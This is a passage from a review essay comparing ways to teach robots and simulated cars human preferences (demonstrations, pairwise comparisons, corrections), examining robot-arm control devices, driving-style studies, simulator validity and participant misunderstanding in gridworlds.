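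The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for the real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. People found the information rule's questions easier, as noted earlier, and said less often that they couldn't tell the two options in them apart. The second difference was statistically significant for driving and tossing but not for the Fetch. At the end of the two simulations, people preferred the behaviour the algorithm had learned from the information rule. Participants were teaching their own preferences, so the researchers could not count wrong answers as they had in the earlier simulations.

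The result of a study that compares demonstrations with comparisons therefore also depends on the rule for picking pairs. Comparisons will look worse with volume removal than with the information rule, and in the worked example the gap between a random pair and a good one was even larger. Ghosal and colleagues used random pairs when they tested comparisons alone, and let the algorithm choose its questions only when it was also choosing between kinds of feedback.

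A question can be easy to answer and still seem odd. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) argues that questions that are informative for the robot may still seem arbitrary or misleading to people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) could separate difficulty from oddness, because participants rate how easy the questions are separately from whether they understand the questions' purpose. Participants teach a robot to carry a mug of coffee while keeping it upright and away from a laptop and a person, and the experimenters vary both how the robot picks its questions and whether it explains them.

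### Several kinds of feedback on several tasks

Some researchers have compared more than two kinds of feedback on more than one task. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, grouped the ways of teaching a machine into four archetypes: showing, categorising, sorting and evaluating. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, used one kind of feedback for each archetype and built an algorithm that chooses which to ask for next. The four kinds are demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and yes-or-no judgements of a single behaviour.

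Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the algorithm on four tasks with a computer as the teacher: estimating a list of eight numbers directly, solving an abstract control problem, landing a spacecraft in the simple video game Lunar Lander, and placing toppings on a pizza. On the last three, the algorithm requested one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, with an occasional further demonstration on Lunar Lander. On the estimation task, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions and then comparisons. The researchers did not allow demonstrations on that task because a demonstration would have revealed the answer.

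The order changed when the researchers gave each kind of feedback an effort score: 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no judgement. The algorithm then selected yes-or-no judgements much more often. These scores were examples, not measurements of people's effort, so the study shows that effort can matter but not which kind of feedback is most useful for the effort it takes.

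Fitzgerald and colleagues also varied whether each question began from a new situation or always from the same one. Demonstrations from a new situation can be highly informative, but repeated demonstrations from the same situation are nearly identical, so the algorithm learns little after the first. The variety of starting points, which is separate from the difficulty of the task, can therefore also favour one method. On average across the tasks, the algorithm that chose which kind of feedback to request did better than algorithms that used a single kind or a fixed plan of three demonstrations followed by comparisons.

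*Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) compares kinds of feedback on a version of the pizza task. The teacher was again a computer, which produced its demonstrations by searching for the best arrangement of toppings. After 20 demonstrations, the algorithm's pizzas scored 0.999 for similarity to the teacher's ideal. The score was 0.665 after 20 comparisons, 0.432 after 20 corrections and 0.186 after 20 yes-or-no judgements.

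These scores are for an algorithm that assumed the same form of reward as the teacher. Callaghan tried three forms for the teacher and three for the algorithm, and demonstrations scored highest in all nine combinations, but their lead varied a great deal. With the same teacher and an algorithm that assumed a different form, demonstrations scored 0.584 and comparisons 0.560. The task and the feedback were the same, so a small gap between methods may be due to the algorithm's assumptions rather than to how easy the task is.

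Callaghan also had eleven people teach both the pizza task, with a mouse, and Lunar Lander, with a keyboard. The algorithm chose which feedback to request, so the study doesn't rank the methods, but it does show how a technical shortcut can affect which one the algorithm chooses. With the computer teacher, the algorithm had nearly always asked for demonstrations on Lunar Lander. With people, one version asked mostly for corrections and then comparisons, and its landings got worse as the session went on. The human teachers were probably not the cause. To save time, Callaghan had limited the algorithm to a stored set of 2,200 landings, and when he reran the simulations with that set, he saw similar choices and a similar loss of performance.

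Metz and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using computer-generated feedback in ten environments. The two kinds of feedback about features of behaviour generally gave the best results, while other kinds matched or beat comparisons across environments. Demonstrations gave the best results on Swimmer, in which a simulated body moves through a fluid by bending its joints. The effect of adding noise to the feedback also depended on the environment. Noise worsened results more on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running body, although feedback about features was less affected than the other kinds. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final behaviour, especially with corrections.

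The ranking of the methods therefore changes from task to task even when no person is involved. But none of these simulations measured how easy the tasks are for people to demonstrate. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated teacher makes no mistakes, that people do, and that the mistakes probably depend on the kind of feedback. In Swimmer, an extreme case, a computer can supply expert demonstrations, but *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a paper on software for collecting human feedback, warns that people may be unable to demonstrate such tasks at all.

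## Robot arms: how the controls shape the feedback

A poor demonstration on a robot arm may mean that the movement itself is difficult, or that the person struggled with the device that steers the arm. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made steering difficult in their coloured grid, but real arms already have this difficulty because every way of steering one is awkward for some movements. An experimenter who finds that comparisons improve on demonstrations therefore may not know whether the result applies to robot arms in general or only to the control device used, such as a keyboard.

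### Keyboards, hands and pushes

The arms in these studies mostly have seven joints. With a keyboard, the person moves only the gripper at the end of the arm, and a computer works out how the joints should move. Robotics researchers call this remote control teleoperation. A keyboard offers few directions at a time, so smooth curves tend to come out as a series of short straight moves. A Stanford AI Lab blog post by one arm study's team describes a participant with extensive experience controlling robots whose demonstration was choppy and stopped short of the goal. The post attributes this to the mismatch between the arm's many joints and the controller's few inputs. It adds that a more complex controller probably wouldn't help much, because people find those unintuitive.

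People can also guide the arm through the movement by hand, which researchers call kinesthetic teaching. The motors hold up the arm's weight, and the person doesn't have to translate a movement into key presses. But they must stand within reach of the robot, be strong enough to move it, and watch the whole arm, not just the gripper. Getting the path and the speed right in the same attempt is also hard, so *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023) lets people demonstrate the two separately.

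Finally, people can correct the arm by pushing it while it moves on its own. This takes less work than a full demonstration because the person changes only the part that is wrong. But they have to notice the mistake in time, which depends on whether they can tell where the arm is heading.

### The same tasks with different controls

Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people teach an arm the same three tasks by hand guidance, with a joystick and with hand gestures that a sensor tracked. The robot then replayed each recorded movement at least three times. These are the shares of replays that succeeded:

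| | Picking up a peg | Measuring with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand guidance | 88.0% | 83.0% | 58.1% |
| Joystick | 99.2% | 80.3% | 53.1% |
| Hand gestures | 92.7% | 72.2% | 48.8% |

The joystick was 11 points ahead of hand guidance on the peg but 5 points behind on the cable. Picking up a peg from above requires little turning of the gripper. The other two tasks require much more, and joystick users had to split each movement into separate shifts and turns. The peg and cable figures each come from only 16 demonstrations, so the reversal could be due to chance.

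The cable was the hardest task with every control, and success varied more between tasks than between controls. But wrapping the cable took about 24 seconds by hand and more than a minute with the joystick or gestures, while the peg took 17 seconds with even the quickest control. A study that scored only success would therefore attribute most of the difficulty to the task and miss the controls' large effect on time.

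Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, also trained robots on the demonstrations. One person demonstrated each of three tasks 100 times with each of three controls: hand guidance, a virtual-reality controller and a spacemouse (a desktop device for steering in three dimensions). Robots trained on hand-guided data were the best at opening a drawer and at turning a glass upside down, but did worse at pressing the pump of a sanitizer bottle, even though that is easy to show. The recording contained the positions of the gripper but not the force of the person's push, so a robot that returned to the same positions might not press hard enough.

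The effort people report also varies with the control. In *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (2022), participants rated a spacemouse about twice as laborious as hand guidance (59 against 31) for fitting a bracket with two arms. The 12 students in Li and colleagues' user study needed less practice with hand guidance than with the other controls (p = 0.038), but most would not choose it for large-scale data collection because of the physical load.

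The robots in these experiments copied movements and did not infer rewards. The results still matter for reward learning, because an algorithm that infers a reward from demonstrations is limited to the movements the controls allowed people to make.

### Five demonstrations or fifteen comparisons

The best-known arm study to test whether comparisons improve on demonstrations had participants control the arm with a keyboard. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues introduced DemPref, an algorithm that starts with demonstrations and then queries the user for comparisons. They tested it against Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that infers the reward from demonstrations alone. Bıyık and colleagues also reported this user study in a longer journal article.

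Fifteen people taught the Fetch arm the reaching task with both methods, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants gave five demonstrations for the standard method, and one demonstration and 15 comparisons for DemPref. The robot then performed three movements under each learned reward, with the goal and obstacle in a new arrangement, and participants judged the results.

Participants preferred DemPref when asked which robot had done the task better and which system they would rather use for a similar task (p = 0.0201 for both). In separate ratings, they also scored the DemPref robot significantly higher for accomplishing the task. They did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), although several had complained about the keyboard. DemPref took about 45 seconds to produce each comparison, for a total wait of more than 11 minutes, and one participant remarked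 that the system with five demonstrations had taken less time overall.

The researchers chose the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons so that a simulated teacher would bring both systems about equally close to the true reward. Otherwise, DemPref might have won simply because it received more information. But the simulated teacher produced its demonstrations with an optimiser, so five demonstrations were as informative as one demonstration and 15 comparisons only for a teacher who had no trouble steering. The human participants had trouble steering with a keyboard. The standard method relied entirely on their steering, while only one of DemPref's 16 inputs did. The study is a fair test of which system works better with that keyboard, but it cannot show how either would perform with controls that people find easy.

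Poor steering may not explain the whole result. The robots trained on demonstrations alone did worse than the researchers expected, and in many cases did not even reach for the goal. In several of these cases, the algorithm had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. This did little harm in the training layout, but in one test layout the obstacle was closer to the robot, and staying away from it earned more reward than reaching the goal. The researchers expect that more varied training layouts and better-designed features would have prevented this. Features are the measurable aspects of a movement, such as its height above the table, from which the algorithm builds the reward.

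A simulation in the same work also points to a cause other than the keyboard. The researchers started DemPref with zero, one or three demonstrations, all from the optimiser. Three worked better than one on a driving simulator and in the game Lunar Lander. On a simulated Fetch arm, three worked worse than one but better than none. They suggest that good demonstrations are harder to produce on the arm. Nobody pressed keys in this simulation, so any such difficulty came from the task or the optimiser.

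### Guiding the arm by hand

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) also recruited 15 people, but had them guide a seven-joint Franka arm by hand. Five people taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from the user, and five to scoop with a cup and then pour. Each person taught their task with four algorithms and gave each algorithm six pieces of feedback.

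The researchers' own algorithm used two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. It treats each piece of feedback as better than some alternative. For a demonstration, it makes small random changes to the movement and learns a reward that scores the original above the altered versions. Two of the three rival algorithms, behaviour cloning and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, each used six demonstrations. The third, which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues developed for Atari games, used two demonstrations and four comparisons.

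The mixed feedback produced the lowest average regret on all three tasks. On the task of keeping a distance, the new algorithm did significantly better than all three of the algorithms it was compared with. On the other two tasks, it did significantly better than the Atari method and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, but not than behaviour cloning. Participants thought it had learned their task better than the other three had. Their ratings of how easy it was to give feedback did not differ significantly between the algorithms.

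The DemPref study suggests replacing most demonstrations with comparisons. Mehta and Losey's results give little support for this, since the Atari method replaced four of six demonstrations with comparisons and did poorly. But it replaced them one for one, while DemPref's participants answered 15 comparisons in place of four demonstrations. A comparison usually carries less information than a good demonstration, so a one-for-one swap puts comparisons at a disadvantage. The Atari method also normally learns from far more data than six inputs. Because each algorithm in the user study had its own mix of feedback, the study cannot show whether the algorithm or the mix caused the poor result.

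In a simulation, Mehta and Losey varied only the kind of feedback given to their algorithm, again with six inputs. Combining demonstrations, corrections and comparisons gave the lowest regret. Corrections alone, or corrections with demonstrations, did better than demonstrations alone, comparisons alone or the two combined. The researchers attribute this to the robot updating its reward after each correction but receiving all the demonstrations at once. If so, demonstrations might have done better if the robot had updated between them.

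They also tested DemPref with 500 simulated people. DemPref outperformed their algorithm when the robot knew all three features that mattered to the person. When the robot knew only two, DemPref got worse as it received more comparisons, because it interpreted every answer as being about those two. The Fetch study avoided this problem by telling participants which three things to care about and giving the algorithm a feature for each. The case for adding comparisons therefore also depends on whether the designers know in advance what people will care about.

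### How the robot's behaviour changes corrections

With two of the rival algorithms, Mehta and Losey's participants could have corrected part of the robot's movement instead of demonstrating all of it again. They kept demonstrating because, after two demonstrations, the robot was still far from doing what they wanted. A correction is useful only if most of the movement is already right, so the kind of feedback people give depends on the robot's performance as well as the controls.

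Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each participant watched an arm place 64 coloured shapes into holes and pushed it towards the right hole whenever they thought it was going wrong. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. The researchers also varied the legibility of the arm's motion, meaning how soon an observer could tell where it was heading. Some participants saw exaggerated movements that revealed the goal early, some saw short, efficient ones, and some saw movements that began towards the wrong place.

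People missed 3% of the better robot's failures and 11% of the worse robot's, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust the better robot and let more of its mistakes pass. People also pushed the better robot unnecessarily in 10% of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2% for the worse robot. When the motion was efficient or exaggerated, they intervened earlier with the better robot than with the worse one. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue could also explain the missed failures, since the worse robot needed three times as many corrections, although people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

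Some algorithms treat the absence of a correction as approval. The worse robot was heading for failure 48 times per participant, and participants missed 11% of these cases, so such an algorithm would count about five failures per participant as successes. With the better robot, participants missed 3% of 16 cases, which would lead to less than one such error each. The arm, the task and the way of giving feedback were the same in both cases, so a study that compares corrections with another method may get a different result if it starts with a better robot.

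The legibility of the motion had no detectable effect on how often people missed a failure or stepped in unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues found that more precise corrections take more physical effort, as is commonly assumed, but the relationship was weak. Each of the six conditions had only ten people. The researchers also treated every correction as independent when analyzing timing and effort, although each person gave many, so those results look more certain than they are.

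### Are comparisons needed on robot arms?

A reader of the DemPref study might argue as follows:

1. People who steer a robot arm from a keyboard give poor demonstrations.
2. An algorithm that has only poor demonstrations learns a poor reward.
3. People can judge which of two arm movements is better even if they could not perform either.
4. Participants got a better robot from one demonstration and 15 comparisons than from five demonstrations.
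5. Therefore, teaching a robot arm requires comparisons.

The first premise is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of participants' complaints and examples of their movements rather than a measurement of demonstration quality. The second is generally true, but the trouble with the obstacle shows that an algorithm can also learn a poor reward from too few training layouts. The third needs a qualification, because one participant found it tricky to work out what they were being asked in the comparisons. The fourth is the study's main result and is based on participants' own judgements of the robots.

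The conclusion is broader than the premises, which concern people using a keyboard. Better controls might remove the effect. If people guided the arm by hand, they might give better demonstrations, and five such demonstrations might teach the robot as well as one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Studies by Vanc and colleagues and by Li and colleagues provide some support for this, since hand guidance improved results on most of their tasks. But their tasks differed from those in the DemPref experiment, their robots did not learn rewards, and nobody has repeated that experiment with hand guidance.

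Defenders of the study can reply that real users may not be able to choose their controls. Someone operating a robot in another building cannot take hold of its arm, and some people lack the strength or the reach. Mehta and Losey give the example of a teacher who cannot reach the far side of a table. This teacher's demonstrations will all stop short, but the teacher can still say which of two movements gets the object across. If the aim is to help people who are limited to a keyboard, an experiment without the difficulty of steering would be less realistic.

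The reply justifies using comparisons where the controls are poor, but it doesn't show that robot arms need comparisons in general or that comparisons are the only remedy. The study didn't test having people correct the arm or demonstrate in more varied layouts, and either might have helped. Repeating the study with both a keyboard and hand guidance would show how much of DemPref's advantage comes from the controls. If the advantage remained with hand guidance, the training layouts or the algorithm would be more likely causes.

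### Small groups of students

Most of these studies had between 8 and 15 participants. A study in which 15 people use both systems has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large, about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The DemPref result on ease of use is therefore weak evidence that the two systems were equally easy. In Mehta and Losey's study, a different group of five people taught each task, so if an algorithm did better on one task than on another, the cause could be the task or the people who taught it.

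The participants were also mostly young and connected to a university. Li and colleagues recruited students aged 19 to 29 in computer science or engineering. Wang and colleagues recruited from their university community and accepted only people who could stand for up to an hour. Older or weaker people would probably find it harder to guide an arm by hand, so the advantage of hand guidance over a joystick might shrink or reverse for them.

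Participants also had little time to practise. Those in the DemPref study had some time to get used to the keyboard, but an operator who controlled a robot arm this way every day might give demonstrations good enough to make the comparisons unnecessary. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by training their robots on data from one person who had practised equally with all three controls, but they could not tell whether another person would have done best with the same ones.

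## Driving simulators: how people drive and how they want to be driven

Most drivers have years of practice and can easily show a car how they drive. Someone who steers a robot arm every day may eventually be able to demonstrate exactly the movement they want, but a driver who follows closely and brakes late may not enjoy riding in a car that does the same. This difference between how a person performs a task and how they want a machine to perform it for them is called the own-behaviour gap.

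On a robot arm, a gap between how people do a task and how they want it done is hard to tell apart from clumsiness, because few people have a usual way of steering seven joints. Drivers, by contrast, have a usual style, which researchers can record, play back and compare with other styles.

### Passengers in their own cars

Researchers who taught cars to drive from demonstrations had generally assumed that people want a car to drive the way they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption on 15 students with driving licences. In the first session, participants sat at a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. They practised for 5 to 10 minutes and then drove a 9.6-mile course, which they were told to drive as they would on real roads.

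The same people later came back as passengers. They rode through four parts of the course: two lane changes around a slow car, a stop at a light followed by a left turn, and a right turn on green. They experienced each part in four styles, in random order. One was their own recorded driving, one was another participant's, and the other two were an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had created by demonstration. Participants did not know that one of the styles was their own. They rated each ride on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, preference for everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

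In a pilot, people recognised their own driving from quirks caused by the simulator, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. To disguise the recordings, the researchers changed the scenery and the other cars, adjusted the controls and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble.

To compare driving styles, the researchers gave each drive a defensiveness score based on measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at the junction. They normalised the measures across participants, so the average participant scores about zero and higher scores mean more defensive driving.

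On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one part of the course, so the other six gave their own style the top rating, alone or tied, on every part. The p-value may overstate the certainty of the result because the test treated about 60 choices from only 15 people as independent observations.

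The difference was significant on the second lane change and the left turn, but not on the other two parts. On the first lane change, the average preferred style was more aggressive than participants' own, probably because of the choice of styles. The "defensive" car scored −0.22 there and the aggressive one −0.77, so both drove more aggressively than the average participant. A careful driver who liked the "defensive" car best would have counted as preferring a more aggressive style than their own.

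Careless ratings would not explain the result on the left turn. The aggressive car scored −1.82 there and the defensive one 0.77, so people choosing at random from the four styles would have appeared to want a more aggressive car than their own.

Most participants believed the style they preferred was their own. On each part of the course, 12 to 14 of the 15 preferred the style they had rated as most like their own driving, and the correlation between the two styles' defensiveness was 0.86. But 7 to 10 of them misidentified their own style, and the correlation between the perceived and actual defensiveness of their driving was only 0.40. One participant said the recording of their own driving left more room than they would have.

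Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But participants rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so they may instead have liked a ride first and then assumed that it resembled their own driving. Either way, their recorded driving was a poor guide to the ride they wanted.

### Why better demonstrations would not help

The gap between how people drive and how they want to be driven is a reason to use comparisons even with people who demonstrate perfectly. Clumsy mistakes tend to vary between attempts, so they partly cancel out over many demonstrations. A habit is the same every time, so more demonstrations only strengthen the algorithm's inference that the person wants it.

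Suppose an algorithm is trying to learn how many seconds a passenger wants the car to stay behind the one in front. If g is the own-behaviour gap, s the typical random error in the estimate from a single input and n the number of inputs, then:

typical error after n inputs = √(g² + s²/n)

An invented driver stays 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead but wants to be driven 2.5 seconds behind it, so g is 1 second. The driver is consistent, so s is only 0.3 seconds for demonstrations. Comparisons avoid the gap between how the driver drives and wants to be driven, but each answer gives only a rough idea of the right distance, so s is 2 seconds for comparisons. The table also includes a second driver whose g is 0.2 seconds.

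| Typical error in seconds | 1 input | 4 inputs | 10 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, gap of 1 second | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Demonstrations, gap of 0.2 seconds | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Comparisons | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

When the gap between how people drive and how they want to be driven is 1 second, comparisons overtake demonstrations after four inputs. When it is 0.2 seconds, this takes about 98 inputs, so demonstrations still work better after ten. Which method works better can therefore depend on both the length of the session and the size of the participants' gap.

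Basu and colleagues had participants rate whole rides instead of comparing pairs, and they did not train a car on either demonstrations or comparisons. Their results show that demonstrations can teach the wrong style, but they do not show that an algorithm would find the right one from comparisons.

Participants were asked to drive as they usually do. If they were instead asked to drive as they would want a chauffeur to drive, and could do so, much of the gap between their driving and the driving they prefer might disappear. Basu and colleagues suspect that people may be unable to demonstrate the style they want, but they did not test this. Their results lend the suspicion some support, since participants who wrongly believe they already drive defensively may see nothing to change. A study that recorded the same people under both instructions could show whether the gap shrinks.

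### Recent systems for personalised driving

Some engineers still assume that people want a car to drive as they do, which Basu and colleagues questioned. *STAGE* (2026), which describes a system for generating driving in different styles, argues that riding in a car should feel much like driving it, because people may trust an unfamiliar style less and take over more often. But the system also has a slider for choosing a style, so passengers can ask for a calmer style than their own. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they learned only which of four styles people liked best, not the style they wanted. Researchers could use a slider to directly measure the gap between how people drive and how they want to be driven, by comparing each person's chosen setting with the score of their own driving.

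*Drive My Way* (2026) presents a driving model that takes instructions about style and learns a user's longer-term preferences. In one of its user studies, people watched short clips the model produced under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions, and judged whether each clip matched the intended style. The model did better than two earlier systems. The study tested whether the car follows instructions rather than how people want to be driven, since a person can agree that a clip shows aggressive driving without wanting to ride in that car.

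*I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025) found that participants' errors and risk-taking as drivers had no effect on their attitudes to autonomous vehicles. This supports the idea that driving habits reveal little about what people want from a car, but only indirectly, because the result concerns attitudes to the technology rather than preferences between driving styles.

### Five features and ten questions

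In the driving study by Sadigh and colleagues, participants did not have to steer. Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives two reasons for avoiding demonstrations: people struggle to coordinate the joints of a robot arm, and drivers can show a car only how they drive, not how they want it to drive. The second reason would apply even to the most skilled driver because, unlike the first, it does not depend on how hard it is to demonstrate.

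In each question, the participant compares two drives by an orange car, each five time steps long. A white car moves the same way in both.

The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of five features of the drive:

reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄ + w₅f₅

The researchers defined five features by hand: closeness to the edges of the road, position in the lane, the difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, whether the car points along the road, and closeness to the other car. The algorithm learns only the weight of each feature, and starts by treating every direction of the weight vector as equally likely.

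The algorithm chooses its questions by volume removal, a rule that Bıyık and colleagues later criticised for favouring pairs that are too alike to judge. If the person picks drive A, the share of candidate weights removed equals the probability the algorithm gave to B. A question where A has a 90% chance of being picked is therefore guaranteed to remove at least 10% of the weights, while one with equal chances removes 50% whichever drive the person picks.

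Sadigh and colleagues use an optimiser to design each question from scratch, including the starting positions and the white car's movements, rather than choosing pairs from a prepared list. In simulations with an ideal user who had hidden weights, this algorithm came closer to those weights than one that used random scenarios or one that searched a fixed list. When the researchers no longer required that a car could actually perform the drives in a question, choosing informative questions still helped, but designing them from scratch did not. The advantage of designing questions therefore came from the task's constraints on how a car can move.

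The researchers then tested the algorithm with people. Each person answered ten questions, and everyone began from the same reference distribution of weights. Participants then rated driving based on their learned weights, a slightly altered version of those weights and a greatly altered one, using a seven-point scale. They tended to prefer the learned weights, which suggests that ten answers were enough to produce a reasonable reward.

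But most participants ended up with very similar weights, so Sadigh does not claim that the method can personalise a car. She attributes the similarity to the limitations of the features and the simulator. The shared starting point may also have contributed, since ten answers may not have been enough to move the weights far from it. The study was meant to test whether people could use the algorithm and did not include demonstrations, so it is evidence that comparisons can work for driving, but not that they work better than demonstrations.

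### What the choice of features builds in

When experimenters pick the features, they decide which preferences participants can express. The speed feature in Sadigh's study is the square of the difference between the car's speed and the limit, so a car going 5 miles per hour below the limit gets the same speed score as one going 5 above it. No weight on this feature can represent a preference for driving slightly below the limit, which is the kind of defensive driving that Basu's participants tended to choose. The algorithm can only infer that a passenger with this preference doesn't care much about speed.

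A missing feature can also lead the algorithm to attribute a preference to the wrong feature, as DemPref did when it was given only two of the three features that mattered. None of Sadigh's five features measures how hard the car brakes. Suppose drive A stays near the speed limit but ends with sharp braking, while drive B is slower and smoother. A passenger who picks B for comfort will appear to prefer driving below the limit. Some of Basu's participants did judge the rides on aspects that the researchers had not measured.

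A weighted sum also fixes the trade-off between features, so an extra metre of distance is worth the same loss of speed score in every situation. Basu and colleagues found that the difference between people's own driving style and their preferred style changed with the driving task (p = 0.010). To represent a passenger who is cautious about lane changes but relaxed at junctions, the designer would have to add features that distinguish the two situations.

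Simulated users do not reveal these problems if their rewards use the same five features as the algorithm, because a correct set of weights then always exists. Later in the dissertation, Sadigh acknowledges that the learned reward may never match a person's true reward if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, or if it depends on a feature the designers missed.

These assumptions can affect the results of a study that compares methods. If how people drive differs from how they want to be driven mainly in comfort, and the features measure only speed and position, the study may find that demonstrations and preference comparisons produce nearly the same reward. The methods would look equally good because neither learned reward could represent what the participants cared about.

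### Which kind of validity a comparison needs

Driving researchers distinguish two kinds of simulator validity. A simulator has absolute validity if measurements of people's driving in it match those on the road, and relative validity if the values differ but the conditions rank in the same order. Suppose drivers average 50 miles per hour on a wide road and 40 on a narrow one. A simulator in which they average 60 and 48 has relative validity for the effect of road width, but not absolute validity for speed.

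Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019) systematically reviewed 44 studies that directly compared simulated driving with driving on the road, on measures such as average speed, lane position and number of errors. About half of the studies found absolute or relative validity, and a third found neither. The reviewers also concluded that a more realistic simulator is not necessarily more valid.

To show which method works better, a simulator seems to need only relative validity, but it must have that validity for the methods themselves. A simulator that correctly ranks drivers' speeds on wide and narrow roads may not correctly rank demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations depend on how people drive in the simulator, while comparisons depend on how they judge a ride in it, and the simulator may distort their driving and their judgments by different amounts.

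Suppose a person drives at 45 miles per hour on the road and wants to be driven at 43. In a simulator without any sense of motion, they might drive at 52 and choose a ride at 46. The simulator preserves the direction of the own-behaviour gap but increases its size from 2 to 6 miles per hour. In the table of following distances, a change in the size of the gap reversed which method did better with ten inputs. Researchers therefore need more than relative validity for the gap to establish which method would do better on the road. They also need its size to be roughly right, compared with the random error in each method.

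Basu's simulator did not move, which the researchers note may have limited participants' sense of speed. Participants most often rated its similarity to their daily driving at +1 on a scale from −3 to +3, and several had trouble with the brakes or the steering. The smoothing removed only sideways wobble on the expressway, so awkward braking could have survived in the recordings. This matters most for the left turn, where the defensiveness score included braking distance and the time taken to stop, so some of the gap there may have come from difficulty with the brakes. Earlier research cited by Basu and colleagues also gives reason to expect a real gap, since it found that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control.

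A simulator can also give accurate averages but inaccurate results for individuals. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, 30 experienced drivers took a road test with an expert assessor and drove two simulators. Results from the two simulators were largely consistent, and harder scenarios had the expected effects, but drivers' performance in the simulators had little relation to how they drove on the road. This might not matter for a study of the average effect of road width. But a personalised car has to learn what one passenger wants, so researchers would also need to check that people who choose a cautious ride in the simulator choose one on the road.

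## Gridworlds: participants who misunderstand the task

The experimenter invents the rules of a gridworld, and participants have to learn them from a few screens of instructions. In a driving simulator, participants already know what a red light means and what happens when they brake. Some gridworld participants get a rule wrong, and they may then answer every question carefully but still teach the machine a different reward from the one the experimenter gave them.

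### Four causes of a wrong answer

When a participant picks the worse of two routes, the recorded answer looks the same whatever the cause. There are at least four possibilities:

- The participant has a wrong belief about how the world moves, for example that a van gets stuck when it hits a roadblock.
- The participant has a wrong belief about the goal, for example that hitting a roadblock costs far more than it does.
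- The participant is not paying attention and clicks at random.
- The participant understands the task and is trying, but misjudges a close call or presses the wrong key.

The last of these, ordinary noise, is the only one that the Boltzmann choice model describes. Mistakes from noise are most common when the two options are nearly equal. Inattentive people make as many mistakes on easy questions as on hard ones. People with a wrong belief make the same mistake every time the belief matters and answer well otherwise.

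### A wrong belief about one cell

Here is an invented map with six cells:

| Start | Roadblock | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | Road | Road |

Each move costs $1, driving onto the roadblock costs another $1, and arriving earns $10. The short route through the roadblock takes two moves and earns $7 (10 − 2 − 1). The route around it takes four moves and earns $6.

Suppose an algorithm knows everything about this map except the extra cost of the roadblock, x. The short route then earns 8 − x and the long one 6. If β is 1 and a participant takes the short route in a share P of their drives, the cost that best explains their choices is:

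x = 2 − ln(P / (1 − P))

| Participant | Drives on the short route | Inferred cost of the roadblock |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the rules, makes ordinary mistakes | 73% | $1 |
| Chooses a route at random | 50% | $2 |
| Thinks a roadblock costs $5 | 5% | $5 |
| Thinks a van gets stuck at a roadblock | 0% | As high as the algorithm allows |

The algorithm learns the true cost only from the participant who understands the rules, even though that participant takes the worse route in more than a quarter of their drives. Random choices make the two routes look equally good. The participants with wrong beliefs are the most consistent of the four, so, as with a driver's habits, more data makes the algorithm more certain of the wrong answer. If the algorithm is deciding between a cost of $1 and a cost of $5, each drive the long way round multiplies the odds of $5 by about 3.5. After ten such drives,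 the odds favor the false cost by more than 300,000 to one.

A participant who thinks a roadblock costs $5 has a 62% chance of taking the long route in all ten drives. Their data would then be identical to those of someone who thinks the van gets stuck at a roadblock. An experimenter could tell the two apart by showing each of them the two complete routes and asking which is better. Someone who expected the van to get stuck will usually choose the short route after seeing the van arrive, while someone who has the cost wrong will still choose the long one.

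If a study explains the movement rules badly, its results will tend to favour comparisons of complete routes over demonstrations. Participants who misunderstand the goal will give misleading data in both formats.

Comparisons lose this advantage when participants see only short clips, because they then have to imagine what the van could do next. A van can still earn $7 from either the start or the corner below it. But a participant who thinks roadblocks trap vans believes that a van at the start can earn only $6, and so will prefer a clip that ends in the corner.

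### The delivery task

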